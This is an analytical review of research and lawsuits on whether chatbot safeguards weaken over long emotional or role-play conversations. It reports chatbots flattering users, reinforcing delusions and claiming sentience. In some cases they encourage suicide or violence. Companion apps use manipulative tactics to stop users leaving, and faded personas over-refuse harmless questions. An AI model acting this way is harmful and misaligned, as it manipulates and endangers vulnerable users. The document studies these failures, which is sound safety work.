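The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which were not the most capable models available at the time. None reasoned before answering, though Qwen can and the researchers turned this off. Nobody appears to have published the same activation measurements for newer commercial models, whose internals are generally closed to outside researchers. The closest test of newer systems scores their replies rather than their activations.

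*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from four companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Simulated users started with ordinary topics such as homework or small talk, then increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, or came to depend on it. In one condition they did all three, and in a control condition they did none. Each of the 800 conversations lasted up to 12 turns. A language model scored every reply from 0, for maintaining a boundary, to 3, for actively reinforcing the user's behaviour.

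The control makes this a better test of cause than the case studies, because the same characters appear with and without the growing attachment. When users escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models scored significantly higher than in the control condition, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant increase. The significant increases ranged from 0.24 points for GPT-5 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash. By the tenth turn of one conversation, Gemini told a recently widowed man that he was more to it than "a session of data", a claim much like Llama's.

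The models also differed in how their replies changed over the conversation. Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models became steadily more accepting of the relationship as the users escalated. GPT-5's scores barely rose from turn to turn, though they were higher than in the control condition. The two Claude models stayed level or became slightly more resistant. Because these users followed a schedule of early, middle and late behaviour, a rising score combines the effect of more intense messages with any effect of the earlier conversation.

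The ranking is suspect because Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and was also the main judge, and the two Claude models came out best. Singh and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 score the same replies. Its scores put the eight models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98, but showed a significant increase in only four. The order is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the size of the differences depends on the judge.

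Larger and smaller models from the same company tended to behave alike, and the smaller Claude model was the most resistant. Singh and colleagues conclude that post-training matters more than size. This is plausible, although companies also differ in their pre-training data and other choices that outsiders can't see. The results do show that a model can keep an emotional distance through twelve turns of growing attachment from a user.

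## Whether a longer conversation is in itself more dangerous

Even if a chatbot's replies never got worse, a long conversation would carry more risk than a short one because it contains more replies. Suppose one in 200 replies to a despairing user is harmful, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one harmful reply is about 10% in a conversation with 20 replies and 87% in one with 400. The common claim that safeguards wear out is a stronger one, that the same message gets a worse answer late in a conversation than it would have at the start. To test this, researchers have to put the same message after different amounts of earlier text.

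### OpenAI's statement about long exchanges

OpenAI itself supported the claim in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a post about users in distress. The news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company as writing that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline the first time, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

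OpenAI's admission deserves some weight, because the company can see far more long conversations than any outside researcher and the admission was awkward while it faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. However, the passage gives no rate, no cause and no length at which the problem begins. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates for recognising risk that emerges gradually, through subtle or changing cues. That is a slightly different problem, because a chatbot could miss a pattern spread over 50 messages even if its training hadn't weakened.

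### Fading attention to instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already measured a related effect in much shorter conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, they had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to sound joyful. At every round, the researchers replaced one copy's message with a fixed test question, and a short program scored how well the other copy's answer followed its instruction. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could have picked up only from the partner's messages.

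One possible cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues added up the weights on the system prompt:

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,s)

α(t,i) is the weight on token i when the text is t tokens long, and s is the system prompt's length in tokens. If the model weighted all tokens equally, π(t), the system prompt's share of attention, would be s/t. A 500-token prompt would get half the attention at 1,000 tokens and 5% at 10,000.

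The measurements, from a smaller LLaMA2 model, didn't follow that smooth curve. The system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the chatbot was writing a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Length alone would have reduced it during the replies too, so the other speaker's text seems to matter. Li and colleagues say only that attention to the system prompt and obedience to it faded together, and they call a causal link a hypothesis. Boosting attention to the system prompt made the chatbot's behaviour more stable, which fits the hypothesis, but the boost might have helped even if fading attention wasn't the original cause.

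Even if later messages do weaken instructions at the start of the context, that can't fully explain what OpenAI described, because safety training changes the model's parameters instead of adding text to the context. A companion app's system prompt is at the start of the context, and it may contain both the character and the rules for a crisis. The user is less safe if the rules lose influence, but may be safer if a character such as a jealous boyfriend does.

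### A fading persona can make a model safer

*Persistent Personas?* found this second effect. The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Gaston and the vampire Lestat, and generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about its childhood or favourite books, and in others the user made everyday requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. The researchers then took ten versions of each dialogue, from empty to complete, and followed each with the same 450 test questions. Some questions were dangerous, and others only sounded dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python script.

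The models refused more of the dangerous questions as the dialogues grew longer, approaching the refusal rate they had without a character. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about hurting someone at the start of the dialogue but refused it after 102 rounds. The characters also became less distinct, with 41% fewer word patterns separating their answers from the default model's by the final round.

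After the interviews, models also refused harmless questions more often, including one about staging a violent scene for television. A user who enjoys dark fiction might find such a chatbot useless.

These results show that length does not always weaken safeguards. But the added text was calm (only one of the 102 everyday requests mentioned feeling "a little down"), and the user's lines came from fixed lists, so the user never grew attached to the character or reacted to what it said. The characters also faded more slowly in interviews about themselves than in everyday tasks. Emotional role-play keeps returning to the character too, so a companion persona may last longer than one used for everyday tasks.

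### Replaying real conversations

The best evidence that a longer history can make replies worse comes from people who were harmed. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took 589 conversation histories from 18 of the people whose chat logs the earlier Stanford study had analysed. They tested newer models on these histories by replaying them:

1. They selected a stretch of up to 20 messages that showed a particular chatbot behaviour, such as declaring love or discouraging self-harm.
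2. They gave the model under test the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply.
3. GPT-5.1 judged whether the reply showed the behaviour.
4. They discarded the reply, put back what the original chatbot had written, and moved on to the user's next message.

The experiment on length used the same test messages but added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. These figures are evidently for GPT-5.4, because that model discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of its replies in the main test and is the one whose results the paper plots at different lengths.

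Failing to discourage self-harm is different from encouraging it. In the main test, the judge found no reply in which GPT-5.4 facilitated self-harm, and adding messages had no clear effect on whether it facilitated harm in general. The change is closest to step 1 on the six-step scale, missing a sign of risk. That can still be serious if the user has just said they want to die.

Perhaps the model was only copying the original chatbot, whose bad replies become more numerous as the history grows. To check, Moore and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores:

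score = a + b × (N / 100) + c × (p / 0.1)

N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that already showed the behaviour being scored. So b estimates the effect of 100 more messages when p stays the same. It was about 6 percentage points for romantic and other relationship behaviours, 4 points for delusional ones and minus 4 points for discouraging harm. Because these estimates hold p constant, the chatbot copying the same behaviour from its earlier replies can't account for all of the change.

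However, p measures only one behaviour at a time. The added messages also contained the user's distress, the couple's private vocabulary and whatever else had built up between them. The experiment didn't test neutral text of equal length in their place, so it measures the effect of continuing this particular conversation, which may differ from the effect of length.

The 30.0% and 41.1% figures are also hard to compare because the second comes only from longer conversations, since short ones don't have 350 earlier messages to add. The test items on discouraging self-harm came from six people, so dropping some of their conversations could by itself change the rate. Testing the same conversations at every length would solve this. Moore and colleagues did so for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but don't report doing it for self-harm.

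Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer, which hints at how a long history might matter. Qwen3.5-397B frequently justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as creative writing or role-play. In one case, it described a romantic fiction as "ongoing and established" in its reasoning and concluded that it should keep up the persona. At the first message, no fiction would have been established yet. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what produced an answer, but this is what one would expect to see if a long history made harmful replies more likely in role-play.

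### Why a replay can understate the risk

Moore and colleagues also replayed the conversations with GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. It did considerably better the second time.

| Behaviour | Original conversations | GPT-4o in replay |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

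Part of the gap comes from selection. The researchers chose stretches in which the original replies showed these behaviours, and a second attempt at an unusually bad reply will usually be better. The rest may come from what the replay left out, such as ChatGPT's system prompt, its memories of other chats and the exact model version. Researchers usually reach models through an API, a connection for software developers that bypasses the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two routes and notes that tests almost never use the apps in which people have these conversations.

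Harm also can't compound from one turn to the next in a replay. If GPT-5.4 tells a user that it loves them, the researchers discard that reply, and the user's next message responds to a different one. In real use, the user might respond to the declaration with a deeper confession.

The method can also overstate risk, because the model under test continues from hundreds of messages that another model wrote, and its own replies might have kept the conversation from reaching that point. The test is fairly realistic, however, for a user whose app switches to a new model in the middle of a relationship.

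### Five models inherit the same conversation

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, compared how different models respond to the same conversation history. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn user who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. Lee talked with GPT-5.0 Instant in the ordinary ChatGPT interface for 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens. During the conversation, the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee log evidence for his theory, although nobody had assigned it this persona.

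The researchers then gave this transcript to five other models, presenting Anima's replies as each model's own. Each model answered a set of test prompts with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. Human raters scored the answers for risk and safety.

GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were riskier, and tended to get worse as the conversation grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were safer, and intervened more strongly when they had more of the conversation. Every model received the same text, so length can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that the difference is whether a model treats the history as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate".

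404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes several of the answers. When Lee raised suicide, Grok praised his "readiness" and presented death as a transformation (steps 4 and 5 on the scale). The researchers called this advocacy rather than mere agreement. Gemini described Lee's family as a threat to his bond with the chatbot (step 3). When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 declined to present it as true and offered to help him write that he was frightened and couldn't carry this alone. Claude told him to step away and call someone.

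The safer models also drew on their long, affectionate history with Lee, which a chatbot meeting Lee for the first time would not have had. They often took responsibility for what "they" had said earlier, so that a change of course wouldn't feel like a betrayal.

The results from Lee may not apply to every long conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing only five models, using an adaptive script and leaving out delusions about AI itself. The adaptive script matters less than it seems to, because it adapted only while the researcher was producing the transcript, and every model then got an identical copy. The criticism about AI delusions is hard to reconcile with the transcript, in which the chatbot claimed to be waking up. A bigger problem is that the full transcript was both longer and more extreme than its first half. By turn 116, Lee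 believed he could edit reality. The safer models may have become more cautious because the danger was obvious by then, and they might do less well in a conversation that stays tender and only mildly sad for 400 turns.

### Becoming safer but less willing to talk

A chatbot can also respond to mounting signs of risk by backing away. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The order differed between clients, and the therapists put every disclosure into their own words. They then checked each reply from OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model, for five things:

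- naming the risk
- expressing empathy
- encouraging the user to reach out to someone
- giving a specific resource, such as a crisis line
- inviting the user to keep talking about it

Sentio University's *New Sentio Research* reports that only 14% of the 829 replies invited the user to continue. By the seventh disclosure, an invitation was about one-sixth as likely as at the first. Yet the model nearly always expressed empathy and told the user to seek support, and it got better at naming the risk with more disclosures.

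Judd and colleagues consider this a hazard because the user may feel dismissed and stop seeking help. They cite research showing that asking about suicide in a clinical setting doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. But the therapists judged the replies against clinical guidelines, and no real users took part, so the study didn't measure whether users felt rejected.

Seven turns is not a long conversation. Each turn in this experiment also added one risk factor, so the result can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the disclosures. It seems far more likely that the model was responding to the disclosures than to the extra messages.

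### Why the results point in different directions

The experiments look contradictory if they are all treated as tests of length. Set side by side, they differ in almost everything else.

| Study | What filled the added turns | Models | What the researchers scored | Change as the text grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chat between two copies of a model | LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 | Following a system prompt | Fell |
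| *Persistent Personas?* | Interviews or everyday requests | Seven models playing characters | Refusing dangerous questions | Rose |
| Moore and colleagues | Earlier messages from harmful real chats | GPT-5.4 | Discouraging self-harm | Fell |
| Nicholls and colleagues | A worsening delusion | Five models | Risk and safety | Tended to worsen in three models and improve in two |
| Judd and colleagues | One new risk factor per turn | OLMo-2-32b | Inviting the user to continue | Fell |

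The content of the added turns probably explains most of the disagreement. Recipes and interview questions didn't push the models toward accepting a harmful story, and they diluted the character description. The real chats and Lee's transcript supplied hundreds or dozens of examples of a chatbot going along with the user. Research on attacks against safeguards, cited by Nicholls and colleagues, found that a model's tendency to repeat what is already in the context grows with the number of examples. The text that users built up in these conversations could have the same effect, even though they weren't attacking anything.

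The choice of model matters at least as much as the length of the conversation. In the main test of *DelusionEval*, the share of replies that discouraged self-harm ranged from 5.7% for Qwen3.5-9B to 71.1% for GPT-5.4 set to high reasoning. Adding 350 messages lowered the share for GPT-5.4 in its default setting by about 11 points, which would still leave it ahead of most other models in shorter conversations.

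The same reply can be rated good or bad depending on what researchers score. Suppose a user says they can't go on, and the character answers that it can't discuss this and gives a hotline number. That reply would pass a test of refusals and might pass a test of discouraging self-harm, but the therapists would give it a lower score for ending the conversation. A model could therefore improve on refusals while getting worse ratings from therapists over the same 100 turns, and two studies could correctly report opposite trends.

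It is harder to explain why, with more history, GPT-5.2 became more protective of Lee while GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, discouraged self-harm less often in the replayed chats. Lee's delusion may have been easier to recognise than the danger in a real relationship, where a wish to die can follow hundreds of loving messages. Differences between the models or the scoring methods could also be responsible, and nobody appears to have run both models on both sets of conversations.

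To settle the question for role-play, researchers would need to send one character the same suicidal message after neutral, affectionate and despairing conversations of equal length. Ding and colleagues made a similar comparison using coding sessions and meaningless filler. For emotional role-play, the affectionate condition would be the most informative because it is the one where neither the user's words nor the chatbot's would give much warning before the final message.

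## How user and chatbot intensify each other in real chat logs

In a live conversation, the chatbot's reply influences the user's next message, which in turn influences the chatbot's next reply. Replay tests such as *DelusionEval* leave out this feedback, but logs of complete conversations capture at least part of it.

### From disclosure to isolation

Suppose a user tells a companion character that they feel like a burden to their family. The character says that it understands and that nobody else sees the user as it does. The user finds this comforting and spends the evening in the chat instead of calling their sister. After a few weeks the sister calls less often too, which the user takes as proof of being a burden. The user then confides something darker and needs more consolation, and the character's claim to be the only one who understands them is now closer to being true.

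This loop can break at any point. The sister might visit anyway, or the character might ask whether she knows how the user feels. It can also start anywhere, and people who are already isolated may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot. So when someone is both lonely and strongly attached to a chatbot, that doesn't show which came first.

Something similar happens between people. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) give the example of co-rumination, in which two adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. Unlike a chatbot, though, a friend eventually gets tired or wants to talk about something else.

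Whether an exchange escalates depends on how strongly each side answers the other. As an illustration, give every message an intensity and suppose that:

chatbot's intensity = b × user's intensity

user's next intensity = a × chatbot's intensity

Each round then multiplies the user's intensity by a × b, so the intensity grows if the product is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

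| Chatbot's response (b) | User's response (a) | a × b | User's intensity after 10 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies, 1.1 | Amplifies, 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| Mirrors, 1.0 | Amplifies, 1.1 | 1.10 | 2.6 |
| Calms, 0.8 | Amplifies, 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.3 |

In the second row, the chatbot only matches the user's tone, but the conversation still escalates because nothing offsets the user's own tendency to intensify. A calming reply could be affectionate and still mention the sister. Real distress is more complex than a single number and also depends on sleep, work and other people.

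### A simulation of flattery and false belief

Moore and colleagues, in their analysis of 19 people's chat logs, cite the simulation by Chandra and colleagues as work on how sycophancy might lead to delusional beliefs. It has a user and a chatbot discuss a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out undecided, and each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer as often as she believes it. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
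2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a belief by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Here, each supporting reply multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If a user starts from even odds and gets twelve more replies for the false answer than against it, the odds rise to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is more than 99% confidence. Early luck matters because a user who begins to lean toward the false answer will state it more often, and a sycophantic chatbot will then support it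 more often.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half the conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled the user less often at every level, so invention alone doesn't explain the result.

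Two remedies helped but didn't solve the problem. One was restricting the chatbot to true statements, which lowered the rate, but the chatbot could still report some truths and omit others. In a conversation about loneliness, for example, a character could dwell on a cancelled visit and an unanswered message without mentioning the friend who came.

The other remedy was to have the user know that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimate how often. This lowered the rate much further, though it stayed above the impartial baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy was obvious enough for the user to discount it. With both remedies, the rate was still above the baseline once 20% of replies were sycophantic, probably because selectively chosen facts are harder to detect than made-up ones. People in a role-play are a little like this informed user,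 since they know that a devoted character is supposed to take their side.

The simulation shows that a loop can develop even if the user reasons perfectly and the chatbot isn't trying to persuade her. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens to people. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist, but unlike most people, she hears only from the chatbot. Her isolation is built into the model, whereas a real user's isolation is partly a result of the loop. Hopelessness also differs from a mistaken belief about vaccines because it is partly a mood and can be self-fulfilling.

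### Turning 391,562 messages into 28 codes

Moore and colleagues got their logs from the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and from people who answered a survey about such harm. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot for just as long and were fine, so their percentages describe only conversations that went wrong and can't show how often that happens.

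The researchers reduced 53 kinds of message to 28 codes covering sycophancy, relationships, delusions, mental health and harm. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fit on a scale from 0 to 10. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, while those about harm needed at least 9.

People then checked 560 messages, ten flagged and ten random for each code. Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, that agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below the 0.61 among the raters themselves. But Gemini tended to find too many matches. In the random half of the sample, it found 49, while the human majority found 25. The frequencies in the study are therefore probably too high overall, though the error varies between codes.

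Most parts of the loop appear in the logs. By Gemini's count, 17 of the 19 users received at least five messages in which the chatbot claimed a unique connection with them, and 16 sent at least five expressing isolation. However, a message about feeling alone doesn't show how often someone saw their friends. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had experienced such a spiral. Moore and colleagues report that the interviews, which included many of their own participants, corroborated the logs.

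Role-play makes the coding harder. The codes for violence exclude fiction and role-play, and the researchers revised their instructions many times to help Gemini distinguish play from sincere statements. But one participant began by writing fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. There may have been no single message at which the story became a belief, and Gemini processed only four messages at a time. If it excludes role-play, it may miss the start of cases like this one, but if it includes role-play, it would count a lot of harmless fiction as delusion.

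### What followed a romantic message

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times likelier to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times likelier to claim or imply that it was sentient. These figures are ratios of odds, not of probabilities. About 22% of chatbot messages were romantic, which gives roughly an even chance of finding one among any three:

1 − (1 − 0.22)³ ≈ 0.53

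No probability can be 7.4 times as high as that. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises it to nearly 90%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the user's message. Its baseline is the whole collection, including long discussions of physics in which neither side would mention love. A romantic message from the user suggests that the conversation is already romantic, and the chatbot may have declared its love first. It would be more informative to compare each message with what the chatbot had been writing just before. A few prolific users also strongly influence the result, since the average user's share of romantic chatbot messages was only 9%.

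Romantic messages from either side also preceded conversations that went on for more than twice as long. To estimate this, Moore and colleagues fitted a formula to the messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message is romantic, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The effect of a romantic message is e raised to the power β₁. Because the last term holds constant the fraction of the conversation completed, this effect mostly compares long conversations with short ones rather than measuring how long romance keeps people talking. Halfway through a 1,000-message conversation, 500 messages remain, while halfway through a 20-message one, ten remain. Romantic messages tend to be in the long conversations. Romance may prolong conversations, people who talk for long enough may eventually turn to romance, or loneliness could lead to both.

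The preprint is inconsistent about how many of the 19 users were romantic. It gives the number as 19 in one passage and 15 in another. An appendix lists 15 who sent at least five romantic messages, so the higher number may include anyone who sent at least one. Moore and colleagues' online summary, which cites the published conference paper, uses 15.

### What followed a suicidal message

About 40 of the 69 suicidal messages (56.4%) met with discouragement or referral to outside help within three messages, and about seven (9.9%) met with encouragement or facilitation. The two groups can overlap, because a chatbot can do both in quick succession. Gemini detected no discouragement or referral after the other 29 or so messages, which makes this failure more common than encouragement and means the finding is based on more messages.

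Both percentages are uncertain. Only three of the 19 users sent more than four suicidal messages, so a few relationships may account for much of the result. The researchers also checked only a sample of the chatbot's replies, in which a majority of human reviewers confirmed seven of ten replies flagged as discouraging self-harm and only three of ten flagged as facilitating it. One disputed reply described a mystical resurrection and may have had nothing to do with the user's own death. The facilitation label is probably more reliable directly after a suicidal message than elsewhere, but some replies flagged there could still be false alarms.

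One participant died by suicide. The logs can't establish whether different replies would have prevented it.

Chatbots seem to have handled violent thoughts worse. The preprint says in one place that they encouraged or facilitated violence after a third of 82 such messages, and in another that they did so after 17%. The lower figure is probably a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence, since the online summary gives 33.3% for encouragement. In one case, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot endorsed retribution.

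### Which side keeps it going

Counting what follows a message doesn't separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 people collected through the same support group and media contacts. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect halves over a fixed number of turns. They estimated how strongly each side influences the other and itself. These strengths are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

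| Influence | Strength of one message | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated push |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a very strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect was nearly gone after a few turns. The delusion continued mainly because the chatbot stayed consistent with its own earlier replies. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would also be delusional.

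The effects of these pushes accumulate when a new one arrives before the last has faded. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, or about once every three and a half messages. If these endorsements were evenly spaced, more than a third of each push's effect would remain when the next one came. They probably came in clusters, which would leave more. The two-line illustration above therefore lacks an important term for the lingering effect of earlier messages. A chatbot that responds partly to its own earlier messages could stay intense for some time after the user had calmed down.

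Mehta and colleagues' statistical model fitted the logs significantly worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence that the chatbot's replies affected what users wrote, but not proof, since something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could have influenced both the user's and the chatbot's messages. The labels may also create some of the pattern. The model that annotated each message also read the three before it, so one delusional message could have made the next look delusional too.

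A controlled experiment would settle the question, but deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical. The timings are also specific to delusions. A user's despair may affect a chatbot for much longer than half a turn, or the chatbot may respond to it differently.

### When the user says goodbye

Logging off gives the user a chance to sleep, see someone or think about something else. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of a short conversation with each of six apps, then sent a scripted goodbye after four exchanges. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

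Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six tactics to keep the user there:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user would miss
- implying that leaving would hurt the character
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye
- describing the character physically holding the user back

The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with 26.5% for Character.ai and 31% for Replika. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none of these tactics.

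De Freitas and colleagues argue that companies have a commercial reason to keep users talking, and the result for Flourish fits that. But they tested the apps from the outside, so they couldn't see whether anyone had instructed the characters to pressure users to stay. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they chose popular characters at random. Begging the user to stay is in character for a possessive boyfriend, so some of these messages may come from the persona rather than a company's plan.

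An experiment to test whether such messages work had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, and participants could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
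| Hint at something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint in the story | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "Leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim that the character needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed longer mainly out of curiosity, and anger led some to send more messages. Enjoyment and guilt had no measurable role. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many of the replies were simply polite. In another experiment, the clinging or restraining messages made participants more inclined to quit the app. The hint, which had held people longest, bothered participants no more than a neutral farewell did.

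The effect was small, about an extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the participants weren't distressed or attached to the character. The hint had the same effect whether they had chatted for five minutes beforehand or 15, but neither is comparable to months of daily intimacy. Guilt in particular might matter far more to someone who believes that the character suffers when they leave. The experiments measured time in a single session, so they don't show whether repeated appeals to stay reduce a user's contact with other people.

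## Documented cases in which a persona is said to have encouraged suicide

Most public information about chatbots and individual suicides comes from lawsuits. A complaint is one side's account and usually quotes a small part of a long record, and a judge who lets the case proceed has not ruled that the claims are true. Three records are detailed enough to show how the conversations developed, and the persona had a different origin in each. Sewell Setzer III talked with a ready-made character from a television series. Jonathan Gavalas used a general-purpose assistant that came to speak as his wife. Al Nowatzki, who was not at risk of suicide, invented a girlfriend on a companion app and gave a journalist the conversations in which the persona urged him to kill himself.

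### Sewell Setzer and a character from television

Setzer, a boy in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. The app lets people create characters and talk with characters made by others. *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the lawsuit, which says he felt he had fallen in love with a character named after Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*. This persona had a personality and a backstory before he sent his first message, and the model had probably seen a lot of writing about Daenerys in pre-training.

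His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. In her complaint she describes ten months in which he talked with several characters, gave up basketball and spent more and more time alone in his room. In late 2023 his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Garcia blames the app for his withdrawal, but it could also have been, partly or wholly, a symptom of the condition that made the app attractive to him.

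Setzer seems to have brought up death himself. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that he told the character he sometimes thought about killing himself. The character told him not to talk like that, and said that it wouldn't let him hurt himself or leave and that it would die if it lost him. He replied that they could die together. The character discouraged suicide, but the reason it gave was that it needed him, and it never broke character to ask about his life outside the role-play.

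In another exchange, quoted in the complaint, the character asked whether he had a plan. He expressed doubts, and it appeared to reply that these were no reason not to go ahead. That would be step 5 (urging suicide) on the six-step scale. But in CNN's account of the same exchange, the character immediately went on to tell him that he couldn't do it, so the reply may have been a badly worded attempt to stop him.

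In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to the character, and it asked him to come. The wording doesn't show that the model had connected "home" with his earlier messages about suicide, which might no longer have been in its context.

Garcia alleged that Character.AI neither alerted a parent nor offered help when Setzer expressed suicidal thoughts. The company has said it takes safety seriously, and it has since limited what minors can do on the platform. A notice above its chats told users that the characters' words were made up. The New York Times reported that Setzer knew the character wasn't a real person, but he evidently became attached to it anyway.

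In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She accepted that the app could be a product under liability law where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling is not evidence that the character contributed to Setzer's death.

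Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in early 2026 to settle several lawsuits from families in Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York, the Los Angeles Times reports. No jury heard Garcia's case. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

### Jonathan Gavalas and a persona he may not have requested

Gavalas, 36, was an executive at his father's debt-relief company in Florida. In August 2025 he began using Gemini, Google's general assistant, for shopping, writing and travel planning. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* reports that he switched to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 15 August and named the chatbot Xia. He died by suicide 48 days later, on 2 October. His father, Joel, later found chat logs that filled 2,000 printed pages, or more than 30 pages a day even if they go back to the beginning of August.

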